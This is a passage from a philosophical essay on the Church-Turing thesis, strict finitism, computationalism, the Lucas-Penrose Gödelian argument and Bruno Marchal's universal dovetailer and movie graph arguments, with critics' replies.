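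Kornai calls his reasoning for the upper bound "highly speculative". It uses a rule of thumb from statistics, that we should sort n data points into no more than √n groups. The result depends heavily on the choice of n. He estimates that about 10⁶³ elementary operations could take place in sequence in the lifetime of the universe, and the square root of that is about 3 × 10³¹. He also cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate of 10¹²⁰ bits, which has a square root of 10⁶⁰.

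If the upper bound were right, 2¹⁰⁰ would exist but 2²⁰⁰ would not. Even very small machines would have too many configurations to count. A machine with 10 states, 2 symbols and a tape of 123 squares, about enough to store 15 typed characters, has more than 10⁴⁰ configurations. A strict finitist who accepted Kornai's bound could not say that such a machine must halt or repeat itself within that many steps, because there would be no such number. Kornai does not go this far. He says he firmly believes in π and its infinite sequence of digits, and he uses his bounds to describe what reasoners with limited memory and time can do.

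Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory computations need, seems to offer a more principled limit. It usually treats a problem as manageable if some program solves it in polynomial time. Arteche argues that this is not what strict finitists mean by "feasible". For example, a program could determine whether White can always win at chess by checking every possible game. There are about 10¹²⁰ games, so nobody could ever finish. But complexity theory describes how the work grows as the input grows. Because the board has a fixed size, the number of games is a constant, and the theory places the problem among the easiest.

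Strict finitists could reply that the constants must be small enough to be feasible, but they would then already need to know which numbers are feasible. They would also lose some of the theory's basic results. One theorem implies that programs can solve more problems in about n² steps than in n, more in n³ than in n², and so on without end, but this series would have to stop if there were a largest number.

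In Arteche's view, complexity theory is about whether a problem has a structure that lets us avoid a long search. In a connected network, we can tell whether a round trip could use every link exactly once by checking whether an even number of links meet at each point. Nobody knows a similarly quick test for a round trip that visits every point exactly once. This difference between the two problems doesn't depend on how much time or energy the universe contains.

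Arteche also points out that polynomial time is defined for Turing machines. To apply it to people, strict finitists would have to assume that the mind is a mechanical computer. They also seem to need the Church-Turing thesis and part of a stronger thesis that Turing machines are about as efficient as any other physically possible computer.

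## What the thesis can and cannot show about minds

The idea that the mind is a mechanical computer is close to computationalism, the view that computations in the brain explain mental capacities such as perceiving, remembering and reasoning. Many writers have thought that computationalism, or at least the claim that a computer could imitate the brain, follows from the Church-Turing thesis. Others have used one of Gödel's theorems to argue that the mind can do more than any machine.

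### From a computing brain to a Turing machine

Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, accepts one argument that leads from the thesis to a conclusion about the brain:

1. Processes in the brain are computations.
2. The functions they compute are computable in the ordinary sense, so an effective method could find their values.
3. By the Church-Turing thesis, some Turing machine computes each of these functions.

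Suppose that when someone judges which of two numerals is larger, a group of neurons applies a fixed rule to signals that stand for the digits. If a person could follow the same rule on paper, then the thesis implies that some Turing machine always gives the same answer. The machine might need far more steps than the neurons and might reach the answer in a different way.

The argument's first premise is that the brain computes, so the argument can't show that it does. This premise is easily left out, as Piccinini describes in a blog post, *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?* His draft of an encyclopedia entry on artificial intelligence said that if Turing's thesis is correct, computers can perform any computation until they run out of memory, and that if mental processes are also computations, computers can reproduce them. Somebody deleted the second condition before publication, so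 the printed entry derived both conclusions from the thesis alone.

The theory that Piccinini mentions in the second condition comes from Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who in 1943 described the brain as a network of simple, idealised neurons. Such a network can compute whatever a Turing machine can if we give it a tape and the means to use it. McCulloch and Pitts thought that this supported the Church-Turing thesis, because it showed that brains compute nothing more than Turing machines do. Piccinini answers that their theory was not plausible even in 1943, and that the thesis does not need its support.

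### The Church-Turing fallacy

In *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain*, Copeland coined the term "Church-Turing fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that something Church or Turing proposed or proved guarantees that a Turing machine can simulate the brain. People who make this mistake often start from the claim that the brain is a mechanism, meaning that it works by physical processes alone, and conclude that a Turing machine can do whatever the brain does.

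In 1992, the philosopher John Searle asked whether a digital computer could simulate the operations of the brain. He took Church's thesis to mean that a computer can simulate anything we can describe precisely enough as a series of steps, so he concluded that the answer was "demonstrably 'Yes'" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). But the thesis of 1936 covers only steps that a person could carry out by rule with paper and pencil, and Searle gave no reason to think that the brain's steps are all of this kind. He was not defending computationalism, since he thinks a simulated brain need not have a mind, just as a simulated storm does not make anyone wet.

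The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland made a similar claim in 1990. They wrote that a standard digital computer with the right program, enough memory and enough time "can compute any rule-governed input–output function", and so can display "any systematic pattern of responses to the environment whatsoever". A counterexample is the pattern of answering "yes" for every program that halts and "no" for every program that does not. This pattern is systematic, but Turing's result about the halting problem implies that no digital computer can display it.

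This counterexample assumes that there is a right answer for every program, so someone who rejects truth-value realism about arithmetic may doubt that the pattern is fully defined. The mistake remains, because a claim about what people can do by following rules doesn't by itself imply a limit on what neurons can do.

Copeland illustrates this with the oracle machine, which Turing described in his doctoral thesis of 1938. An oracle machine is a Turing machine with at least one extra basic operation, which gives the values of a function that no Turing machine can compute. To use this operation, the machine writes a question on its tape between two markers and enters a special state. A component called the oracle then puts the machine into one of two further states, which stand for the answers 1 and 0. Everything else, including the finite program, works as in an ordinary Turing machine. Turing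 deliberately left open how an oracle might work.

If some physical process in the brain did the work of an oracle, the brain would be a mechanism, and even a computer of a kind, but no Turing machine could match it. Copeland does not claim that this is so. He argues that the possibility is open and that we can rule it out only by studying brains and physics. He adds two positions to three that the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird had distinguished:

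| Is the brain a computer? | What could simulate its mental activity perfectly? |
|---|---|
| Yes | A Turing machine |
| No (Searle's view) | A Turing machine |
| Yes, an oracle machine | An oracle machine, but no Turing machine |
| No | An oracle machine, but no Turing machine |
| No (Penrose's view) | No computing machine of either kind |

Copeland also uses the thesis correctly against Searle's Chinese room argument. Searle imagined a person in a room who carries out a program for conversing in Chinese without understanding any Chinese, and concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. His argument requires that a person could carry out every step of the program by hand. Nobody could do that with the program of an oracle machine for the halting problem, because then, by the Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine could solve the halting problem, which is impossible.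 Searle's argument therefore does not apply to the view that the brain is an oracle machine.

### Three routes from the thesis to computationalism

A fallacious argument can still have a true conclusion, and there may be a better argument for it. Piccinini examines three more careful arguments from the thesis to computationalism, which he takes here to be the claim that the functions from neural inputs to neural outputs are Turing-computable.

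The physical route replaces the thesis about effective methods with one about physical systems. In 1991, for example, the philosopher Vann McGee argued that natural forces produce all human behaviour mechanically, so that "according to Church's thesis" a Turing machine should be able to simulate it. Piccinini objects that this argument needs a physical thesis, and that neither the modest nor the bold version supports it.

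The modest thesis, which limits what physical computers can compute, applies to brains only if brains compute, and it does not settle whether they do. If neuroscience shows that the brain is a computer, the modest thesis implies that it can compute only what Turing machines can. Piccinini finds this plausible because brains are small and we have little reason to think they can use anything as exotic as the spacetimes that relativistic computers require.

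The bold thesis applies to brains whether or not they compute. Piccinini's version is stricter than the one Copeland and Shagrir later stated, because it requires Turing machines to compute the functions that physical systems generate, not just approximate them. He argues that any genuinely random process makes this version false. Continuous quantities are also a problem for it, as they were for Turing machines under Deutsch's principle.

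Mathematicians have extended computing to continuous quantities, but this makes the bold thesis even harder to defend. One extension lets a machine use the exact value of a constant with infinitely many digits. If the nth digit is 1 when the nth program halts and 0 when it does not, the machine could answer any halting question by looking up a digit. With suitable constants, every function from strings to strings becomes computable in this extended sense, including those that no Turing machine can compute.

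Piccinini's other objection would hold even if some version of the bold thesis were true. Computationalists want to explain what is special about mental processes, but the bold thesis applies to all physical systems, including a stomach digesting a meal as well as a brain solving a puzzle. If both count as "computational" merely because they are physical, then computationalism is trivially true, and calling them computational doesn't explain why the brain thinks and the stomach doesn't.

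This objection does not affect the weaker claim that a Turing machine could imitate a brain. Piccinini points out that "simulate" can mean replicating something exactly, as when a universal Turing machine runs another machine's program and gives the same outputs, or only approximating it, as when a program models the weather. If any approximation counts, however poor, a computer can trivially approximate anything. Under a stricter standard, the answer depends on the system. A program can list the possible futures of a random system but cannot predict which will occur. In a chaotic system, small errors grow quickly. An error that starts at one part in a billion and doubles every tenth of a second becomes as large as the quantity itself in about three seconds.

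Copeland's *The Broad Conception of Computation* describes an imaginary device that compares two continuously varying electric charges and prints 1 if they are exactly equal and 0 otherwise. No fixed level of accuracy is enough to reproduce its output. A Turing machine that receives only the first three decimal places of each charge cannot tell 0.5000 from 0.5001, and if it received more places, it would still miss any difference beyond the last one.

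The philosopher David Chalmers argues that noise removes this difficulty in practice. If noise swamps every difference smaller than 10⁻¹⁰ on some scale, a Turing machine that tracks differences down to 10⁻²⁰ does as well as the system reliably can. Copeland replies that Chalmers assumes a fixed limit below which the noise never falls. Without such a limit, each gain in precision might require a new program, and there might be no effective method for finding all these programs. It seems reasonable to assume a limit for brains, whose neurons are noisy, but this is an assumption about physics and biology, and the truth of the Church-Turing thesis does not depend on it.

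The second route stays with the thesis of 1936 and tries to show that mental processes themselves follow effective methods. In 1980, the philosopher Judson Webb adapted Turing's analysis of a person calculating to people in general. He proposed four conditions:

1. A person can be in only finitely many internal states.
2. A person can distinguish only finitely many states of the environment.
3. The internal state and the state of the environment together determine the next internal state.
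4. They also determine which of finitely many basic actions the person performs.

If people satisfied Webb's conditions, we could write a finite table of their behaviour, like the table for the calculator with 66,550 possible combinations. Piccinini objects that Turing's reasons for the limits apply only to calculation. A person who calculates by rule must be able to tell her states of mind apart, but someone catching a ball or recognising a voice doesn't need to, so her states could differ by amounts too small for her to notice. Neuroscientists routinely describe neurons with continuous quantities, which allow infinitely many states. People might still satisfy Webb's conditions, but neuroscientists would have to discover this.

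Turing thought that intelligence requires more than following rules. In 1948, he wrote that an infant's mind needs both discipline and initiative to become intelligent. He identified discipline with the kind of rule-following that his machines carry out, and said it was "certainly not enough in itself to produce intelligence".

The third route, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett took in 1978, starts from what makes a good psychological theory. If a psychologist explains how people see by supposing that a little person inside the head, a homunculus, looks at pictures, we still need to explain how the homunculus sees. The parts in a finished theory must therefore be simple enough to need no intelligence. Dennett inferred that what these parts do is effective in the intuitive sense, since effective methods are those that "any fool can do". By the Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine could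 then do the same.

Piccinini accepts this for theories that explain behaviour by saying that people follow procedures. If a psychologist says that people follow a procedure, but cannot give instructions for it or explain how anyone follows it, the theory leaves a homunculus unexplained. But a psychologist can also explain a capacity by describing the brain's parts, what they do and how they are arranged, without assuming that any part follows instructions. The psychologist Fred Attneave had already stated the ban on homunculi in 1961, without mentioning effective methods or Church's thesis.

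Copeland's imaginary electrical devices show the gap in Dennett's reasoning, which is that a mindless part need not be doing something a person could do by rule. A component that stores two charges and delivers their sum needs no intelligence. But if charge varies continuously, the component can add quantities that no finite string of symbols can represent, so no Turing machine can do the same task for every pair of charges.

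### The Lucas-Penrose argument

In Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, the argument runs in the opposite direction. The philosopher John Lucas used Gödel's first incompleteness theorem to argue that no machine can be an adequate model of the mind. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books, published in 1989 and 1994, and suggested that quantum processes in the brain might explain how people go beyond machines. With its premises spelled out, Lucas's version is:

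1. Someone proposes a particular machine as a model of the mind. The arithmetical sentences that it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system S, meaning a set of axioms with exact rules of proof.
2. S is consistent and includes simple arithmetic.
3. Every such system has a sentence G that it cannot prove.
4. G is true, and we can see that it is.
5. So a mind can do something that this machine cannot, and the machine is not an adequate model of the mind.

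The third premise is Gödel's theorem. Gödel showed how to construct, from ordinary arithmetical vocabulary, a sentence G that amounts to "no number encodes a proof of G in S". If S proved G, some number would encode the proof. Checking a proof is a calculation that S can carry out, so S would also prove that some number encodes a proof of G. This contradicts G, so S would be inconsistent. So if S is consistent, no number encodes a proof of G in S, which is what G means.

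Lucas accepts that we could build a better machine by adding G as an axiom. But the new machine corresponds to a new system with its own unprovable sentence, so the argument applies again. Adding an operation that produces one such sentence after another doesn't help either, because the operation becomes part of the machine, and the enlarged system has an unprovable sentence of its own. Lucas compares the argument to a game in which his opponent goes first and has to choose one definite machine.

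The Church-Turing thesis bears on the first premise, which equates machines with formal systems. A Turing machine's finite table already gives exact rules for producing sentences, so the premise doesn't need the thesis for Turing machines. But Lucas wanted a conclusion about machines in general. He argued that any machine has a definite, finite number of kinds of operation, which we can represent on paper by rules. A person with enough time and patience could then write out a copy of the machine's work, which would be a formal proof. He allowed the machine a randomising device, provided that it chose only between permitted steps.

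If a person can copy every step of a machine's work by rule, the thesis of 1936 implies that a Turing machine can do the same work. But the claim that every machine works in such steps is a physical one, close to Gandy's Thesis M. An oracle machine for the halting problem is a counterexample, if one can exist. Lucas partly avoids this problem by definition, because he says that any system that could answer its own Gödel question correctly would not be a machine "within the meaning of the act". On that definition, a brain that worked as an oracle machine might not count as a machine, and his conclusion would then be compatible with the brain being an entirely physical mechanism.

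Penrose noticed that his own version of the argument applies to oracle machines almost unchanged. Copeland finds this suspicious. We can imagine oracle machines that answer halting questions about Turing machines, others that answer halting questions about those oracle machines, and so on. The argument seems to imply that mathematicians surpass every level of this hierarchy, which Penrose found alarming. He suggested that human insight might be unable to solve the whole halting problem, and might just differ from what any particular machine can do. Copeland points out that some problems are too hard for Turing machines but easier than the halting problem, and that the physics of the mind might lie at such an intermediate level.

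Webb used the Church-Turing thesis to argue against Lucas. If Lucas has an effective method for finding the sentence that defeats any given machine, then by the thesis a Turing machine can follow it too, so his skill at defeating machines does not distinguish him from one. If his method is not effective, we have less reason to trust that it always works. Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, the text of a 1990 talk, replies that a machine could carry out each particular refutation, but that people also grasp a general style of argument that no program fully captures. He compares his critics to a finitist who accepts every instance of a pattern but refuses to generalise. Understanding a style of argument may well go beyond following a method, as Gödel also thought. But Lucas's critics doubt that people have any such ability that machines lack, and the comparison gives them no reason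 to change their minds.

### Truth and consistency

Lucas said in his talk that he had relied on Gödel's theorem rather than Turing's simpler result about machines because Turing's result shows that there are things no computer can do, but not that people can do them. Gödel's theorem supplies a sentence that the machine cannot prove and that Lucas thinks we can recognise as true.

Lucas's argument relies here on truth-value realism, because it needs a notion of truth that goes beyond what S can prove. If an arithmetical sentence were true only when the axioms we have adopted prove it, and those axioms were the ones in S, then the machine's failure to prove G would not be a failure to prove a truth, since S neither proves nor refutes G. Lucas also needs "number" to mean an ordinary number, since G is false in some nonstandard models of S.

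For Peano arithmetic, G is equivalent to the claim that the axioms are consistent, and so to the claim that a program searching for a proof of 0 = 1 from them never halts. Seeing that G is true therefore amounts to knowing that this program runs forever. Truth-value realism implies that there is a fact about whether it does, but not that we know that fact.

The standard reply to Lucas concerns this gap. What Gödel's reasoning establishes is a conditional:

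If S is consistent, then G.

The machine can also prove that if S is consistent, then G is true. To get from this to G, it would have to prove that S is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out if S is consistent. A person can assert G only if she has some other way of knowing that S is consistent. As Putnam pointed out, we can see that if S is consistent, then G is true, but it doesn't follow that if S is consistent, then we can see that G is true.

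In 1961, Lucas answered that people may reasonably assert their own consistency. We sometimes contradict ourselves, but we treat contradictions as mistakes and correct them, whereas an inconsistent system proves every sentence. A mind is therefore unlikely to be a crudely inconsistent machine. This is weaker evidence that all our mathematical beliefs are consistent, since a contradiction may stay hidden for a long time. Lucas mentions that naive set theory seemed like common sense but turned out to be inconsistent.

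By 1990, Lucas relied more on the opponent who proposes the machine. We can ask this opponent whether the machine can prove G. If the answer is yes, the machine is inconsistent and a poor model of the mind. If no, there is a sentence it cannot prove, so it is consistent and we can conclude that G is true. But we then know G only because the opponent told us that the machine cannot prove it. If we gave the machine the same information as a new premise, it too could use the conditional to derive G. Lucas could object that the new premise makes it a different machine, but we also could not assert G before we were told.

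Penrose concludes, as Copeland states it, that human mathematicians do not find out what is true by using an algorithm that they could know to be sound, meaning that it yields only truths. If so, they could still be using a sound algorithm that they cannot know to be sound, or one that occasionally goes wrong. Neither possibility requires the brain to do anything that a Turing machine cannot.

Quinon argues that the Lucas-Penrose argument fails because it is circular. She is responding to Krajewski (2020), who accepts that, by Gödel's theorems, we cannot prove our own consistency or fully describe our notion of a natural number. By her account, Krajewski holds that the argument needs the extra assumption "I am consistent", and that it fails because nobody can formalise this everyday statement without changing its meaning. Quinon thinks that someone might manage to formalise it. Her objection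 is that a consistent machine cannot recognise its own consistency, so anyone who assumes at the start that people can recognise theirs has already assumed that people surpass machines.

This diagnosis seems better than Krajewski's because it would still apply if we found a perfect formal description of a mind. Quinon also considers a different extra assumption, that people can refer to the ordinary numbers and not to a nonstandard model. This assumption would settle what G means by excluding nonstandard "proofs". But someone can understand what it means for a program to run forever without knowing whether it will, so the assumption cannot replace knowledge of consistency.

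### What an opponent of arithmetical realism can grant

Someone who rejects object realism can follow the whole dispute. Formal systems, proofs and machine tables are finite strings or lists of rules, and G can mean that nobody could write out a proof of a certain string from certain axioms. The argument doesn't need an endless tape either. When critics objected that real machines have limited memory, Lucas replied that Gödel's theorem also applies to Robinson arithmetic, a weak theory without the induction axioms, which he described as "only potentially, not actually infinite". A strict finitist could still object that the Gödel sentence for a machine as complex as a brain might be too long for anyone to work out. Lucas suggested that other mathematicians could help, but the sentence might be too long even for all of them together.

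An intuitionist rejects truth-value realism but can still accept the argument for "if S is consistent, then G". The argument works by deriving a contradiction from the assumption that G has a proof, which is enough in intuitionistic logic because G only denies that something exists. An intuitionist can also assert G for Peano arithmetic. The double-negation translation would turn a proof of 0 = 1 in Peano arithmetic into one in Heyting arithmetic, so anyone who trusts Heyting arithmetic has good reason to trust that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

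Lucas's final dilemma does not need excluded middle, although it begins "Either the machine can prove in its system the Gödelian sentence or it cannot". Its conclusion, that the machine is not equivalent to a mind, is negative. If the machine were equivalent, one half of the dilemma would imply that it cannot prove the Gödelian sentence, G, and the other half that it is impossible for it not to prove G. These contradict each other, so an intuitionist can reach the conclusion without assuming that one of the two cases must hold. But she has no reason to accept the premise that, whenever a machine cannot prove G, we are in a position to assert it.

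A realist has no more reason to accept that premise. Even if numbers exist independently of us and every sentence of arithmetic is determinately true or false, a realist still needs a way to tell whether the system that describes a given machine is consistent. No effective method can do this for every system, because it would also identify which searches for a contradiction never end. Realists who claim that we can know by insight what no method can determine are assuming an ability that the argument was supposed to establish.

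## Marchal's claim that computationalism needs arithmetical realism

The Belgian computer scientist Bruno Marchal counts the Church-Turing thesis as part of computationalism, and he holds that the thesis makes no sense unless excluded middle applies to arithmetic. If he is right, an intuitionist can't be a computationalist, though one can still discuss Lucas's argument without accepting that every arithmetical statement is true or false. Marchal also argues that if computationalism is true, the laws of physics must follow from arithmetic. He has defended these claims in papers, a book and many messages to the Everything List, an email discussion group.

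### Yes to the doctor, plus the thesis

Marchal (2004), in *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations*, defined computationalism as three hypotheses:

1. There is a level of detail at which digital parts could replace a person's own parts, including the brain, without changing the person's experience.
2. All digital universal machines can compute the same functions (his version of the Church-Turing thesis).
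3. Arithmetical truths hold independently of you, me, humanity and the physical universe.

He calls the first the "yes doctor" hypothesis. *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (Standish, 2016) describes a doctor who offers to replace a dying patient's brain with a computer that copies the strengths of its connections. If the patient thinks this is too crude, the doctor offers to simulate every atom, and then every elementary particle. Anyone who would accept one of these offers is a computationalist in Marchal's sense. The hypothesis is about survival, so someone could believe that computations explain mental capacities and still refuse the operation.

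The third hypothesis has caused the most trouble, and Marchal's wording of it has changed. In 2004 he called it a version of Platonism limited to arithmetical truth. In October 2006 he wrote that it was only the belief that classical logic is sound for arithmetic, and was unrelated to what a critic called Platonism. By June 2018 he had dropped it from the definition. Marchal (2018) told Russell Standish, who works on computer simulation and helped translate his book, that people read too much into it and that the Church-Turing thesis already requires it. He had listed it separately to show how little he assumed, and in case a jury member was an intuitionist or a strict finitist.

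In another message that month, Marchal (2018) said that he needs excluded middle only for statements about halting. Leaving aside physical accidents, a running program either stops or does not. The statement that a program stops has the form "there is a number n such that P(n)", where a calculation can check P for any particular n. By a theorem that Yuri Matiyasevich completed in 1970, every such statement is equivalent to the claim that a particular polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers.

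Marchal's arithmetical realism is a limited truth-value realism, and it doesn't mention object realism. Marcus (2015) notes that the two views coincide only on a standard reading of mathematical sentences, where some sentences are non-vacuously true if and only if some mathematical objects exist.

Excluded middle by itself is weaker even than truth-value realism. "This program halts or it does not" is true in every model of Peano arithmetic, even if the program halts in some models and not in others. Marchal means more than excluded middle, since he says that an arithmetical statement is certainly true or certainly false whether or not anyone verifies it. But an intuitionist also accepts his example, 3³ + 4³ + 5³ = 6³, because anyone can check that 27 + 64 + 125 = 216. He also describes an arithmetical realist as someone who doesn't take the children out of school for being taught that there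 is no largest prime, but an intuitionist wouldn't either, since Euclid's proof is constructive. Marchal and the intuitionist disagree only about statements that nobody has a method for settling, such as whether Antihydra halts.

### Why a universal language has programs that never halt

Marchal connects the thesis with realism through a diagonal argument. A total function has a value for every number, while a partial function may lack a value for some numbers because its program runs forever on them. One can design a programming language in which every program halts on every input, for example by requiring programs to fix the number of repetitions of a loop before starting it.

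In his 2004 paper, Marchal asks whether a language of this kind, which he calls T-Fortran, could have a program for every computable total function. Cantor's construction shows that it could not. If P₁, P₂, P₃, … are the programs of T-Fortran, a person can compute g(n) = Pₙ(n) + 1 by following a rule. But no program Pₖ computes g, because Pₖ(k) would then equal Pₖ(k) + 1.

Any such language therefore misses a total function that people can compute by rule. Marchal (2023) says in *The Amoeba's Secret* that Kleene tried to refute Church's proposal in this way. Kleene expected Church's system to miss g as well.

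It doesn't, because it also has programs that run forever. Let F₁, F₂, F₃ and so on be all the programs of such a language, and define g as before, with Fₙ in place of Pₙ. Now g has a program, Fₖ. When we run Fₖ on k, it looks up the kth program, which is itself, and starts running it on k. The second run does the same, and so on forever, so g has no value at k and no contradiction arises. Gödel said in 1946 that it was "a kind of miracle" that diagonalisation does not lead outside the computable functions. Kleene named Church's thesis after noticing the same fact.

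No program can pick out the total functions from this list, because we could then list them on their own and repeat the first argument. In *Numbers, Machine and Father Ted*, Marchal (2006) uses the full list to identify each machine with its number, much as coordinates let us identify points with numbers.

In 2018, Marchal concluded that the thesis is "based on arithmetical realism", because it is consistent only if some programs do not halt. He added that no such thesis is possible for total functions alone. That is true if we want a language in which we can tell that every program computes a total function. But Church's 1936 thesis is about total functions, since he required exactly one value for every input. Church could state it because he did not require a method for telling which sets of equations meet that condition.

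Marchal is right that a universal language needs programs that never halt, but excluded middle does not follow. To avoid the contradiction, we need to know only that Fₖ never halts on k. If it halted after t steps, its run would include a step-by-step simulation of itself, which would take at least t steps, and then at least one more step to add one. The run would then take more than t steps, a contradiction. An intuitionist accepts this proof because it derives a contradiction from the assumption that the run ends, without assuming that Antihydra or any other program either halts or runs forever. The constructive principle also named after Church even contradicts the claim that every program does one or the other.

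The yes doctor hypothesis does not need the law of excluded middle for endless runs either. Suppose a digital brain takes 10¹⁶ steps a second for 80 years, or about 2.5 × 10²⁵ steps in total. We could find out whether its program stops within that time by running it. A patient could accept the operation without believing that numbers exist or that every arithmetical statement is true or false. So computationalism, as Marchal now defines it, does not require arithmetical realism. His argument about physics assumes more, because it concerns infinitely many programs, some of which run forever.

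### The universal dovetailer

The universal dovetailer, devised by Marchal, is a program that runs every program on every input. It can't run them one after another, because it would get stuck on the first one that never halts, and it can't generate them all before running any, because it would never finish generating them.

The dovetailer therefore switches between programs, where a "program" includes its input. In a simple version, it runs one more step of every program already started and the first step of a new one in each round.

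| Round | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 | Program 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | step 1 | | | |
| 2 | step 2 | step 1 | | |
| 3 | step 3 | step 2 | step 1 | |
| 4 | step 4 | step 3 | step 2 | step 1 |

The dovetailer eventually runs every step of every program. For example, it runs the millionth step of program 1,000 in round 1,000,999, after about 500 billion steps in total. An ordinary computer can start this procedure, which never ends. Marchal compares the dovetailer to the Library of Babel, Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of all possible books, though if computationalism is true, the dovetailer also produces all possible readers.

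Marchal says that the Church-Turing thesis guarantees that the dovetailer leaves nothing out. He may need only the theorem that a dovetailer can run every Turing machine program. If a digital brain is such a program, the dovetailer will run it, even if there are effective methods that no Turing machine can carry out. The thesis matters only if "digital" covers more than Turing machines can do.

### From copied diaries to physics

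Marchal argues from the dovetailer to physics in eight steps, most of them thought experiments. If a person can survive with a digital brain and body, she can also survive when a machine in Brussels scans and destroys her and another rebuilds her in Helsinki. If the second machine waits a year, the diary she carries will contain no record of the delay.

Now suppose machines rebuild her in both Washington and Moscow. An observer can predict everything that will happen, but she cannot predict which city she will find herself in, because one copy of the diary will read "Washington" and the other "Moscow". Marchal gives each city a probability of ½, mainly to simplify the presentation. He then argues that these probabilities stay the same if one copy has to wait, if the original survives as one of the two people, or if a computer simulates the surroundings well enough.

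Besides survival, these steps assume that the odds depend only on what the copies experience. Without that assumption, a delay could change the odds even if nobody can notice it. A critic could also deny that the traveller has anything to be uncertain about. She knows in advance that each city will contain a person with her memories, and it is unclear what further fact she is trying to predict.

For the seventh step, Marchal assumes a physical universe in which a dovetailer can run forever and someone is about to drop a pencil. The dovetailer will reach her present state infinitely often, in infinitely many programs. In some the pencil falls, and in others it turns into a flying pig. The earlier steps imply that what she should expect depends on all these continuations together. Physics then reduces to finding a measure, a rule for how much each computational history counts.

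Counting gives a definite proportion when there are two copies, but not when there are infinitely many. If we list the histories so that falling pencils and flying pigs alternate, half of them seem to contain pigs. If we list nine falling pencils before each pig, only a tenth seem to, although both lists contain the same histories. Marchal did not supply a measure in 2004. He treats the search for one as a test of computationalism, which would fail if the resulting physics did not match observation.

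Standish suggests giving a program of ℓ binary digits a weight of 2⁻ℓ, so a program ten digits longer gets 1/1,024 of the weight. He says that this measure does not depend on the choice of universal machine, but his definition fixes a reference machine. Changing that machine can change the length of every program. This changes the weights by at most a fixed factor, but the factor can be very large, and it could affect whether a falling pencil is more likely than a flying pig.

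Marchal also wants the measure to cover infinite histories, and here he comes closest to using an actual infinity. At every stage, the dovetailer has taken only finitely many steps. It generates an infinite sequence of digits only in the sense that it eventually writes every finite beginning of that sequence. Yet Marchal has said that computationalism multiplies each of us by 2^ℵ₀, the number of real numbers, at every instant. To get that many copies, we have to treat infinite histories as complete, and excluded middle for halting statements does not provide complete ones. A potentialist could still assign weights to the finite beginnings.

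### A universe too small for the dovetailer

Marchal calls a universe that can run the whole dovetailer "robust", and he accepts that one can block the seventh step by denying that ours is robust. Standish connects this reply with strict finitism, because in a universe that runs out of resources there is a largest number that anything ever computes. He adds that a finite universe would be robust enough for the seventh step if it could run programs for every experience possible in a human lifetime.

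The eighth step is supposed to make the size of the universe irrelevant. It relies on the "movie graph" argument, which Marchal published in 1988. Suppose an artificial brain is made of parts in a glass plate that signal to one another with light, and that its physical activity is enough to produce some experience. A camera films this activity. We then cut the connections between the parts and project the film onto the plate, so each part receives the same light as before.

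The physical activity is the same, but the parts no longer respond to one another. Standish illustrates the difference with the instructions "and" and "or", which give the same result if both inputs are true but different results if only one is. Similarly, the parts under the film do what they did before, but they would not have adjusted if something had been different. Marchal argues that if physical activity were enough for the experience, the film would reproduce it. He finds this absurd and concludes that experiences belong to types of computation, not to physical events at a particular time and place.

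Bruce Kellett, a critic on the Everything List, objected that the brain's physical function still works because the film supplies the missing signals. A materialist could accept this and say that the experience continues. The philosopher Tim Maudlin independently published an argument similar to the movie graph argument in 1989. According to Marchal (2015), both arguments show that computationalism is hard to combine with the view that experience depends on physical activity. Maudlin leans towards giving up computationalism, and Marchal towards giving up materialism. So even if the movie graph argument succeeds, Marchal also has to assume that computationalism is true and that computations can occur without anything physical in order to show that experiences occur without a physical system.

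### Jones and Kellett on existence

Marchal says in his 2004 paper that experiences belong to computations "existing forever in the arithmetical Platonia", which arithmetical realism lets us accept as independent of us. In another message, he says nobody needs to run the dovetailer, because he assumes arithmetical realism.

Peter Jones, another member of the list, accused Marchal of covertly assuming platonism. When Marchal replied in October 2006 that he needed only classical logic for arithmetic, Jones answered, "You need a UD [universal dovetailer] -- a UD which exists. Somehow, somewhere." Jones thinks that numbers do not exist at all. A week later, he explained that mathematical truths can be objective, in the sense that they do not depend on anyone's preferences, without being truths about objects. Mathematical terms can have meaning without referring to anything, as "unicorn" does.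 This is truth-value realism without object realism, and Jones is right that it does not imply that a dovetailer exists.

Kellett made a related objection in the June 2018 exchange. He distinguished the sense in which an integer exists between 2 and 4 from the sense in which the moon exists, and argued that platonists confuse the two. He also found this confusion in the Church-Turing thesis, because a person who calculates must exist physically, while a Turing machine needs only a definition. Marchal replied that the thesis implies nothing about what exists physically. On his view, numbers exist in the basic sense, and the moon exists only as something that observers experience.

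Marchal's reply works for the thesis, since the nominalist's version requires neither the person nor the machine table to exist. But Kellett's distinction between computations and descriptions of them is a serious problem for the claim that the dovetailer runs in arithmetic. He argued that arithmetic contains only the descriptions, and that a dovetailer in Platonia can't compute anything.

Marchal answered by comparing two sets of axioms. Writing s(x) for the number after x, the first set is:

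0 ≠ s(x)

s(x) = s(y) → x = y

x = 0 ∨ ∃y (x = s(y))

He said that this theory contains descriptions of all computations but carries out none of them. In the archived copy of his message, the second theory adds only

x + 0 = x

x + s(y) = s(x + y)

and he said that it is Turing universal, meaning that it can represent every computation. But axioms for addition are not enough. In 1929, Mojżesz Presburger showed that there is a method for deciding every statement of arithmetic that uses only addition. If these statements could express "this program halts" for every program, his method would solve the halting problem. Robinson arithmetic, which is universal, also has two axioms for multiplication:

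x · 0 = 0

x · s(y) = (x · y) + x

Multiplication lets us express divisibility, and so store a sequence in one number. For example, 2³ × 3¹ × 5⁴ = 15,000 stores the sequence 3, 1, 4, which we can recover by factorising. One number can store a complete run of a program in a similar way. The archived copy is missing other lines, so the multiplication axioms may have been lost too. Marchal included Robinson arithmetic in a list of universal systems in 2006.

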